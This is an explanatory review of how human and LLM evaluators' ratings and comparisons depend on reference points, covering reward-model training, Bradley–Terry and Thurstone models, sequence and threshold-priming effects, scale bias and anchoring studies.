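# Relative and absolute judgement in human and language-model evaluators: reference points, framing and preference data

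## Ratings, comparisons and reference points

People and large language models judge the answers that AI systems produce, and developers use these judgements to train and rank those systems. A judgement depends on both the answer and the context in which the evaluator reads it. For example, an evaluator might give an explanation of how vaccines work 5 out of 7, but give the same text a 4 after reading a run of excellent answers, and prefer a livelier explanation when the two are shown side by side. The developer then has two different ratings and a lost comparison for the same text, and must decide which to use as the label for its quality.

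In practice, a preference in a dataset is whichever verdict the collection procedure produced. A rating, or absolute judgement, is a score for one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A comparison, or relative judgement, is a verdict on which of two or more items is better. A ranking puts several items in order and so implies a comparison for every pair, which makes six comparisons for four answers. The evaluator may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to give the verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the field's usual names for LLM judging: pointwise for one text at a time, pairwise for two and listwise for many.

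A number on a labelling form can record either a rating or a comparison. Many labelling screens ask for a number from 1 ("A is much better") to 5 ("B is much better"), with 3 for a tie. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a comparison, even though it looks like a rating. Wang and colleagues also test a hybrid in which the judge reads two texts in one prompt and scores each.

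An evaluator who calls an answer "good" or "better" is judging it against a reference point, which they may see, remember or merely expect. In a comparison, the reference point is the other answer, but in a rating it is left unstated. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback on a single item "lacks any grounding" and so puts a heavy burden on the evaluator to stay consistent. Evaluators have to supply their own standard, and they may use the last few answers they saw.

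### From a verdict to a trained model

To train a language model on human judgements, developers usually train a second, smaller model on those judgements first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this method for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Forty contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these preference labels to train a reward model, which predicts the output a labeller would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The labels had a large effect, since labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter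 GPT-3.

During training, the reward model scores the winning and losing answers separately, each together with the prompt. After training, it scores answers one at a time. It therefore learns from relative judgements but produces absolute scores, which don't record what an answer was compared with or what came before it. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is often only the better of the alternatives shown, so every answer to the prompt may have been wrong.

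Leaderboards use verdicts more directly. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows a visitor two answers, takes a vote (ties allowed), and combines many votes into one score per model. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes the two usual ways of calculating such scores. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, adjusts the scores after every match, so the order of the matches affects the result. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the matches at once, so their order doesn't matter. Other leaderboards replace the visitor with an LLM judge. MT-Bench, in its common form, reports an average rating out of 10, while AlpacaEval reports how often a model's answers win. Arena has also become a substantial business, with annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook.

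### Why comparisons won, and where ratings are coming back

Comparison became the standard training label largely for practical reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing agents tasks for which nobody could write a reward function, such as a backflip. They showed contractors two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. People found comparing easier than scoring in some domains, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning what they wanted. Ratings can also tie, since two answers can both deserve a 3 out of 5 even when every reader prefers the same one.

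Comparison was also more reliable than rating in recent measurements with LLM judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgements to measure how finely a judged benchmark can separate AI systems. The study estimated a ceiling, which is the reliability a single judge would reach with unlimited test questions, where 1 is perfect. When nine judges rated answers from 0 to 5, the ceilings on four sets of questions ran from 0.60 to 0.79. Restricting the panel to six current judges raised them to between 0.80 and 0.93. With comparisons the ceiling was 0.986. Ratings are limited because judges differ over which systems they favour, and adding questions does not average out those differences.

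This result may not hold generally. Anand ran the comparisons on only 11 systems, while most of the ratings covered 42, and the rating scale also made a large difference. On matched MT-Bench questions, replacing a generic 0–5 rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

Comparing answers is also more demanding for the judge than rating them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a strong model of 2024, picked the better answer in 90.5% of cases on one test set when comparing and 88.0% when rating. On another set, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, did better when rating, with 81.6% against at most 75.4% when stating a preference. It is also unclear what comparison adds. In earlier work on scoring academic papers, LLM ratings bunched at 6 and 7, while comparisons picked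 out the more-cited papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this advantage against human scores and found that it came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers.

Ratings have meanwhile returned to training through rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. An LLM judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the resulting score serves directly as the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small example with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. After training, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. *Rubricon* (2026) applies the method to medical questions and tests the trained models against criteria that physicians wrote. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model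 with five different judges, changing only the judge, and its final scores varied substantially. Some tasks need ratings despite their faults. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) concerns the marking of students' mathematics, where the purpose is to give partial credit for a single solution.

### Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

Turning comparisons into scores requires a theory of how comparisons come about. The classic one dates from 1927, when Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Each time a person looks at specimen A, it evokes a value on an inner scale. The value fluctuates from one look to the next, in a bell curve centred on S_A with spread σ_A. Specimen B does the same around S_B. Whichever value is larger at that moment wins. The law follows:

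S_A − S_B = x_AB · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here x_AB converts A's share of wins into standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that both spreads equal σ and that r is zero, so S_A − S_B = √2 · σ · x_AB. In units of σ, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 76% of the time.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that machine learning adopted in 1952. It has almost the same shape and simpler arithmetic:

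P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and one that scores 2 points higher wins with probability 88%. The formula also gives the score gap from the win rate, so an answer that wins 73% of its matches against another must score about 1 point higher. The win probability depends only on the gap, so the scores have no natural zero.

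Training a reward model uses the same formula. Lambert's *Lecture 2* derives the loss for each pair as −log P(the chosen answer wins). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point behind, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that the higher-scored answer wins is then 71% for a gap of 1 point, and it never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

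Both models give each item a fixed score, whichever item it is compared with. Thurstone recognised that a generous mood may raise the perceived quality of both specimens, which makes r positive, while an unusually fine specimen probably makes its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. He judged this contrast effect to be slight for complicated things like handwriting, compared with lifted weights or shades of grey, and set r to zero. Even his full law only allows the fluctuations to be correlated while S_A stays fixed, and Bradley–Terry has no r. Experiments have since found comparisons that violate the assumption of fixed scores, in some cases by adding an option that hardly anyone picks.

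### A test for dependence on the reference point

We can test the assumption by changing only the context, with the answer, the evaluator and the question put to the evaluator held fixed, and checking whether the rating changes. If R(x, c) is the rating of answer x in context c, the rating does not depend on the reference point when R(x, c) = R(x, c′) for every pair of contexts c and c′, apart from random variation.

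A verdict on A against B should depend on B, but the score behind it for each item should stay the same whatever the item is compared with. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in score is about 1 in log-odds. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. Showing C on the same screen should not change the odds between A and B.

The vaccine explanation fails the test when its rating drops from 5 to 4. Preferring the livelier text to it doesn't prove an error, since the livelier text may be better. That preference is harder to justify if the same evaluator would give the livelier text a 4 when reading it alone, below the explanation's original 5.

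Failing the test doesn't prove that the evaluator made an error, either. An evaluator who has just read twenty excellent answers may have a better idea of what a 7 looks like, so the later 4 could be the better-informed rating. The test can show that a rating depends on context, but not which context brings it closest to the answer's underlying quality, which is assumed to be the same in every context.

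Several things can serve as the reference point:

- the items an evaluator has already seen, like the run of excellent answers
- a number in view, such as an earlier reviewer's score
- an expectation, so that a passable answer disappoints from a source with a high reputation
- the wording of the question, for instance "which is better?" against "which is worse?"
- the companion answer, along with any other options on the screen and the baseline model that a leaderboard uses as the common opponent

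Random noise is the variation in verdicts when the same evaluator judges the same answer in the same context more than once. LLM judges show it too. Wang and colleagues measured the probability that a judge attaches to each score from 1 to 9, and when GPT-4o rated without written reasoning, the typical spread on one test set was about 0.8 of a point. A single drop from 5 to 4 could therefore be chance, and only a shift in the average over repeated judgements shows that the context caused it. Each repeat must be a new response. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats were at first stored copies of an earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Collecting more labels reduces noise, but if all the labels share a reference point, it only measures the shifted verdict more precisely.

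Length bias is a preference for longer answers, whether or not the extra words add anything useful. A judge with this bias can still pass a consistency test, because it can give a padded answer the same inflated score in every context.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Position also affects ratings: *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that LLM judges favour score options at particular places in a rubric's list. The standard check for comparisons, described in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is to run each one twice with the order swapped and, if the verdict flips, call it a tie or send it to a person. This exposes the effect of order but doesn't remove the influence each answer has on how the other is judged, because both runs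 show the same two answers.

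## How a rating depends on the other items seen

A rating does not state its reference point, so an evaluator may use the items they have just seen as one. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s with tones, lines and squares, because experimenters know the true magnitude of each item and can measure errors exactly. They call an error towards an earlier item assimilation and an error away from it contrast. The vaccine explanation that lost a point after a run of excellent answers is an example of contrast.

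### Labelling tones and lines

The basic experiment is called absolute identification. A person hears one of, say, ten tones that differ only in pitch and has to give its number, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller drew attention to how badly people do this. They can easily tell two neighbouring tones apart when they hear them as a pair, but they can label tones reliably only in sets of up to about seven, and often fewer.

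Researchers express the limit in bits. Perfect labelling of two equally likely tones carries 1 bit of information, four tones carry 2 and eight carry 3. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists limits from earlier experiments. The limit for pitch was about 2.3 bits, equivalent to labelling five tones without error. It was 1.7 bits for saltiness, or about three solutions, and 3.1 to 3.5 bits for hue, or roughly nine to eleven colours.

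Hearing is not what limits how accurately people label tones. In one experiment, researchers widened the range of a set of tones from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz, and people made almost the same mistakes as before. In another, people labelled two items nearly perfectly when they were the only items in the set, but did much worse on the same two in a larger set.

The errors also depend on what came just before. When Ward and Lockhead played tones of different loudness in 1970, listeners judged a tone to be softer than it was if the previous one had been softer, and louder than it was if the previous one had been louder. This is called assimilation. Items further back had a weaker effect on the same listeners in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong sequence effects. The effects grow with difficulty, and people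 assimilated more when experimenters made lines dimmer and showed them for less time. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by the same three researchers, reports strong sequence effects in how people sorted borderline items into categories.

In one variant, participants saw no items. They guessed a label, then learned the "correct" one. Their next guess still shifted towards that label, so an earlier label can influence a judgement even when there was no earlier item.

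Miller's limit applies only to items that differ in one respect. Answers to a question differ in many respects, and someone who can't label eight levels of loudness can recognise thousands of texts. To give a quality rating, however, an evaluator has to combine all those differences on a single scale.

### The relative judgement model and its rivals

Most theories had assumed that people label a tone by comparing it with magnitudes stored in long-term memory. Stewart and colleagues proposed a model that does not rely on these long-term memories. In this model, the listener notes the difference between the current tone and the last one, converts it into a number of steps on the scale, and adds those steps to the last tone's correct label, which the experimenter has just announced.

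With perfect perception this would give the right answer every time. The model gets its sequence effects by letting earlier differences leak into the current one. In a simplified version with a single earlier difference and a leak of size a:

response = last + (current − last) + a · (last − one before)

Suppose the tones are 8, then 3, then 6, and a is 0.2. The listener starts from 3, adds the true difference of 3, and adds 0.2 times the previous difference, 0.2 × (3 − 8) = −1. The response is 5 instead of the correct 6. This error is towards the last tone (3) and away from the one before it (8), so a single leak produces both assimilation and contrast. If older differences also leak in with smaller weights, the contrast spreads over several earlier items.

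The main rival model, SAMBA, adds a long-term representation of the set to short-term traces of recent items. Brown, Marley and colleagues (2008) presented it in *An integrated model of choices and response times in absolute identification*. In the model, the listener remembers the ends of the range and estimates where the new item falls between them. That estimate feeds a race between the possible labels, and the first label to collect enough evidence is chosen. The model therefore predicts response times as well as choices.

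The two accounts differ over response times, which the relative model does not predict, though Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, granted that it predicts nearly all the classic patterns in people's choices. They also found that accuracy rises after a large jump from one item to the next, which the relative model could match only by fitting other results less well. Stewart's reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, re-estimated the model from individual trials and reproduced the effect, though the model still predicted too little of it. In an older experiment, however, loudness levels were easier to tell apart when each tone was at most one step from its predecessor, as one would expect if people work from differences.

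Unevenly spaced items are harder for a purely relative account to explain, because a given difference no longer corresponds to a fixed number of labels. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, concede that people then need long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out, but argue that this knowledge need not include the absolute size of any item. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* challenges the account more directly, with two experiments that examined the rival processes separately. If people find it hard to judge how an item differs from the previous one, they are unlikely to rely on that judgement for the easier task of naming the item.

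The evidence on response times favours a model with some long-term memory. The dispute matters less to anyone collecting ratings than its intensity suggests, because SAMBA, like the relative model, predicts that a label will change when the set of items changes. Its long-term context is the set of items in the experiment. The relative model also relies on feedback after every item. People who rate answers rarely get feedback, so they would presumably have to start from their own last rating, including any error in it.

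### Range and rank

Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory, from the 1960s, predicts how much a rating should change when the set does. Parducci proposed that people compromise between two habits. One is to divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal parts, one for each point on the scale. The other is to use every point on the scale equally often. The judgement J of an item is a weighted average:

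J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of the other items that rank below it. In experiments, w is usually near 0.5, and it rises when the presentation draws attention to the extremes.

Take an answer whose underlying quality is 60, and rate it on a 1–7 scale, so that the rating is 1 + 6J:

| Other items in the set | R | F | J (w = 0.5) | Rating |
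|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 20, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 180 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 4.15 |

The first two sets have the same worst and best items, and the answer is halfway between them in both. Its rating is still 1.8 points lower in the second set, because four of the five other items are better than it there, compared with only one in the first. In the third set it has the same rank as in the first, but its rating is three-quarters of a point lower because one outstanding item widens the range.

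The mean rating across all six items also rises, from 3.6 in the first set to 4.4 in the second. A batch of mostly good answers therefore gets a higher average, even though each middling answer in it gets a lower score.

The range people use to rate an item can include cases they have never seen. In 1978, Marsh and Parducci ran a gambling game in which players could win up to $200 but never lost more than $100. Players rated the $100 loss only "moderately dissatisfying". They seem to have compared it with a $200 loss that they imagined was possible.

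Decision by sampling, which Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, uses an item's rank but not the range. To value something, a person recalls a few comparable cases, some from the current situation and some from long-term memory, and counts how many the new case beats. Even a score for a single item is then a tally of comparisons. In the table above, the answer would get 0.8 in both the first and third sets, because one better item counts the same however much better it is. The two theories therefore predict different effects of a single brilliant answer on the ratings of the rest of a batch. Under decision by sampling, two evaluators with the same rubric and batch might also disagree because they recall different cases, for example if one has spent years editing good prose.

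### Earlier verdicts in an LLM judge's conversation

An LLM judge doesn't see items from previous conversations, but items it judged earlier in the same conversation stay in its input. Judging many items in one conversation is cheaper, and it gives the judge a history much like a human rater's.

An experiment from May 2026 measured the effect of such a history, called the accumulated message effect. Its sole author wrote 63 test items on code review, content moderation and healthy meals. Twelve models answered a yes-or-no question about each item, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, first in a fresh conversation and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts on other items. Those verdicts were mostly yes, mostly no, or evenly mixed. Most conditions were repeated ten times, for a total of 84,088 model calls.

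The history of earlier verdicts changed new verdicts by an average of about five percentage points, and the most common answer flipped in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Verdicts shifted more than twice as far on items where a model's answers had varied in fresh conversations as on items where it had always given the same answer (0.36 against 0.15 standard deviations). Five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty. Most of the larger models shifted less than smaller models in the same family, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both strong models that spring, still shifted.

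The author interprets the shift as assimilation, a move towards the earlier verdicts, but the direction is the weakest part of the result. The paper gives the sign of its bias score opposite meanings in different places. In a follow-up on the code items, the probability that two small models attached to "yes" rose after mostly negative histories as well as after mostly positive ones. The most extreme examples, five rude or inflammatory comments, show contrast. GPT-4.1 Nano called them inappropriate ten times out of ten in a fresh conversation and appropriate ten times out of ten after a run of rejections. An evenly mixed history also shifted verdicts nearly as much as a mostly negative one.

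The data support the claim that a history of verdicts affects the next one. Replacing the mixed verdicts with fifty factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, reduced the shift on code items from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier judging rather than the length of the conversation.

The estimated size of the effect has other limitations. Outside annotators often disagreed about how to classify the code items. About 7% of the responses contained no clear yes or no, and the average effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. The experiment had no human comparison group.

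### Threshold priming

The direction of the effect is clearer in experiments on search engines. To test a search engine, assessors score documents for relevance to a query, often dozens in a row. In 2013 Scholer and colleagues found that people who began with irrelevant documents scored later ones higher than people who began with relevant ones. They called this threshold priming, meaning that the first documents set the standard by which people judge the rest.

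Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, repeated the test on four models. Each model received a query and a batch of passages to score from 0 to 3. The first four or eight passages were either all worthless (a true score of 0) or all perfect (3). The remaining passages were the same in both versions and had a true score of 2. For a query about the life cycle of the flea, GPT-4o gave these remaining passages an average of 1.74 after four worthless ones and 0.88 after four perfect ones. When there were four first passages and four remaining ones, every model showed significant contrast on at least eight of the ten queries.

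GPT-4o was an exception on a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, where it leaned the other way in the shorter batches. Llama 2 70B's overall effect also reversed when eight passages followed another eight, though the reversal was barely statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first scores may have acted as an anchor in the Llama case, but they did not test this.

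Attempts to remove the effect by prompting have had uneven results. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told models to judge as a person with a given personality would. A highly agreeable persona reduced the effect for both Llama 3 models in all eight set-ups, but for GPT-3.5 in none of them. They didn't check whether the scores became more accurate. More recent judges also show contrast. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of research proposals straight after a rejection and 66.6% straight after an acceptance.

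### Why some designs find assimilation and others contrast

In all these designs, an earlier item usually appears with its score. A perfect passage tends to be shown with a 3, so an experiment that replaces worthless passages with perfect ones changes both the content and the recorded score. If the two affect later ratings in opposite directions, the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, pulled them apart. They gave models a written policy and a borderline request, together with three past cases that were near-copies of it. In one, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The past cases either clearly deserved approval (no running water at all) or clearly deserved denial (the guests had left the tap running for an hour). Yao and colleagues then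 changed the recorded decisions without touching the facts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this share of 65 such requests, in per cent:

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Cases that deserve approval | Cases that deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| None shown | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Deny | 6.4 | 32.1 |

Down a column, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raises approval by 39 points on average, which is assimilation to the verdicts. Across the middle row, cases that deserve approval lower approval of the new request by 24 points, which is contrast with the facts of those cases. For example, ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no water.

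Most earlier experiments compared something like the top left cell with the bottom right one, since good cases normally come with good verdicts. Those two cells differ by only 8 points, although each effect on its own is several times larger. A modest change in the materials or the model could therefore shift such a result in either direction.

The smaller models followed the recorded decisions, by 28 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 23 in GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable pull from those decisions with the same cases. The facts of the earlier cases pushed judgements in all six Claude and GPT models, by 13 to 41 points. A large model that ignores earlier decisions but still reacts to the earlier cases should therefore show contrast in an ordinary batch. An average near zero can also hide shifts on individual requests. In one set-up, the "approve" labels made Opus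 more willing to approve 11 requests and less willing to approve 20.

The effect of other items also depends on how similar they are to the one being judged. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek the past cases of a different request under the same policy, the pull towards the recorded decisions fell from 40 points to a statistically uncertain 6, but a 17-point push away from the facts remained. This is consistent with threshold priming, where the passages answer the same query but are not near-copies of one another, and where contrast is the usual finding. The results for people are less similar. People who guessed without seeing any items drifted towards the last announced label, as DeepSeek does, but listeners also assimilated to the last tone itself, whereas the language models moved away from the facts.

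It is unclear whether the contrast is a mistake. The past cases may unfairly raise the standard, or the model may learn from them what counts as serious under the policy. The first explanation looks better for GPT-6.1 Sol, which agreed with a panel of human annotators in 94.9% of decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often with every set of cases that lacked recorded decisions. But the policy directly settled the answer for only 5 of the 40 requests that the annotators judged, so the panel's answers were largely judgement calls too. Yao and colleagues also chose requests on which DeepSeek was divided, and decisions on clear-cut requests would probably change much less.

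Telling the model to ignore the old decisions only partly works. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced their influence on DeepSeek from 39 points to 22, and a direct instruction not to rely on them reduced it to 29. Judging each item in a fresh conversation removes both effects.

### The numbers on the scale

Even a judge that sees one item in a fresh conversation has the scale in front of it. The five points of a 1–5 scale could just as well run from 0 to 4 or from 3 to 7, and an evaluator who attended only to order and spacing would produce the same ratings with a constant added. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked small open models to rate the coherence of news summaries on four such scales and correlated the results with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank:

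| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1–5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 2–6 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3–7 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The best scale for one model is among the worse ones for the other, partly because models favour particular numerals. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models gave a 4 to most summaries, whatever their quality, and two of the Qwen models leaned towards 2. Range–frequency theory does not account for this, because it treats the labels as interchangeable names for positions in a set. The effect is more like that of an anchor, a number that an evaluator sees before judging.

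Models from the same family tend to favour the same numeral, and Fujinuma used this to correct for the preference. The method lowers the larger model's probability for any score to which a small model from the same family also gives a high probability, which partly cancels the shared preference. Averaged over the four scales, the correlation for Qwen 2.5 14B rose from 0.39 to 0.44. The preference for one numeral weakened as the Qwen models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but it was still present at 14 billion, the largest size in the experiment.

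## How a number shown beforehand pulls a rating

An anchor can pull a judgement towards it even when the number is completely random and describes no earlier item. (Some papers on leaderboards also call the common opponent an anchor, which is a different use of the word.)

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

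### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made such results comparable across questions. They first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for new participants, so that both numbers were ones that some people would have given anyway. The anchoring index is the share of the gap between the anchors that reappears in the answers:

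index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes another question, about the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and those who first considered 2,000 miles gave 1,500, so the index is 1,200/1,930, or 0.62.

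### Why anchors pull

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move towards a sensible answer and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when people produced the starting point themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8, which is only enough time to multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320.

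A second explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To decide whether the anchor could be right, people think of facts that fit it, and those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. Yoon and colleagues describe an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack on the average price of a German car. Participants recognised words like "Mercedes" faster than words like "Golf" after considering 40,000 marks, but more slowly after considering 20,000 marks.

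According to the third explanation, scale distortion, the anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the item. For example, 500 miles may sound short to someone who has just thought about 2,000 miles, so they choose a larger number for the same mental picture of a long river. In support of this explanation, researchers found that an anchor shifted later answers on its own scale but not related judgements on similar scales. However, *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports that anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions that involved other values on the same scale. The last number people had considered made little difference, although under this explanation it should have distorted the scale most.

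Some evidence also contradicts the insufficient adjustment model. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from the anchor. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) keeps the idea of adjustment but proposes instead that people stop early because they avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Participants were less likely to move at least 6 units from an anchor when the limit was 6 than when it was 15.

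The cause of the pull matters for preference labels. Suppose an evaluator sees that someone else gave an answer 3 out of 7. If the 3 only changes how the evaluator uses the scale, the evaluator's opinion of the answer is unchanged, and correcting the scores could recover it. But if seeing the 3 leads the evaluator to look for faults, the opinion has changed, and comparisons and written feedback would probably change too.

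### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Most questions in anchoring experiments have a correct answer that participants don't know. A quality rating is closer to a statement of what something is worth to the evaluator. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether anchors affect such statements. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. It was best to answer honestly, because the experimenters might draw a random price, and a student whose stated maximum was above it then bought the product at the drawn price.

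Students with high digits offered more for every product. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as the fifth with the lowest, depending on the product. Each student's prices still made sense relative to one another. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first price is arbitrary but later ones are consistent with it.

Later studies found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the experiment in 2012 with 78 undergraduates and found no significant effect for any of six products. A Swedish team had earlier found a significant effect for five out of six. Yoon and colleagues ran three more experiments and pooled the results. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for individual products in the original experiment. An extra dollar in the anchor raised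 the offer by about 23 cents, or an index of roughly 0.23.

It made no detectable difference whether the number came from a social security number or a shuffled deck, or whether the students thought they were in a class exercise or an experiment. The effect was stronger for products where the anchors covered more of the range of prices people would pay. For a box of chocolates, $25 and $75 are both more than nearly anyone would offer, so it hardly matters which one a person sees.

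The first of the new experiments included vouchers for a normal and a fancy dinner. The fifth of participants with the lowest anchors offered an average of $20 for the normal dinner and $28 for the fancy one, while the fifth with the highest anchors offered $36 and $51. Each group's prices were coherent, in that both groups offered more for the fancy dinner, but the high-anchor group would pay more for the normal dinner than the low-anchor group would for the fancy one. If anchors affect ratings as they affect prices, two evaluators who start from different numbers could agree on every comparison and still give scores that a developer can't sensibly pool.

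### Professionals and peer reviewers

Anchors also influence professionals. According to the chapter *Anchoring effect*, judges passed sentences almost 8 months longer when the prosecutor demanded 34 months rather than 12. That is an index of about 0.35, close to that of the wheel, although a prosecutor's demand may carry some information about the case. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007), doctors estimated the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at 23% after a low irrelevant anchor and 53% after a high one. Making the doctors accountable for their judgements didn't reduce the effect. However, the treatments they chose did not differ, so an anchor may shift a rating without changing the decision based on that rating.

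Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to evaluating AI answers. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise the score. Most scores stay the same, and authors suspect that reviewers are anchored to their first score. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 108 computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students (*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, 2023).

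All the reviewers read the same invented paper, whose main result appeared in an animated chart. In the control group the animation worked, and the chart showed a score rising from 2.21 to 2.63. In the other group it was stuck on its first frame, where the score rose only to 2.23. After these reviewers had submitted their ratings, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their ratings. The fault gave reviewers no reason to hold the weak first version against the authors. If that version had anchored them, their revised ratings should have stayed below the control group's.

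| Average score | First review (faulty chart) | Revised review | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 1–10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evaluation, 1–4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring on either score. The null result is more convincing for the evaluation score, which the faulty chart had clearly lowered and the revision brought back to the control group's level. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference excludes a gap as large as the original one, so reviewers did not simply keep their first score.

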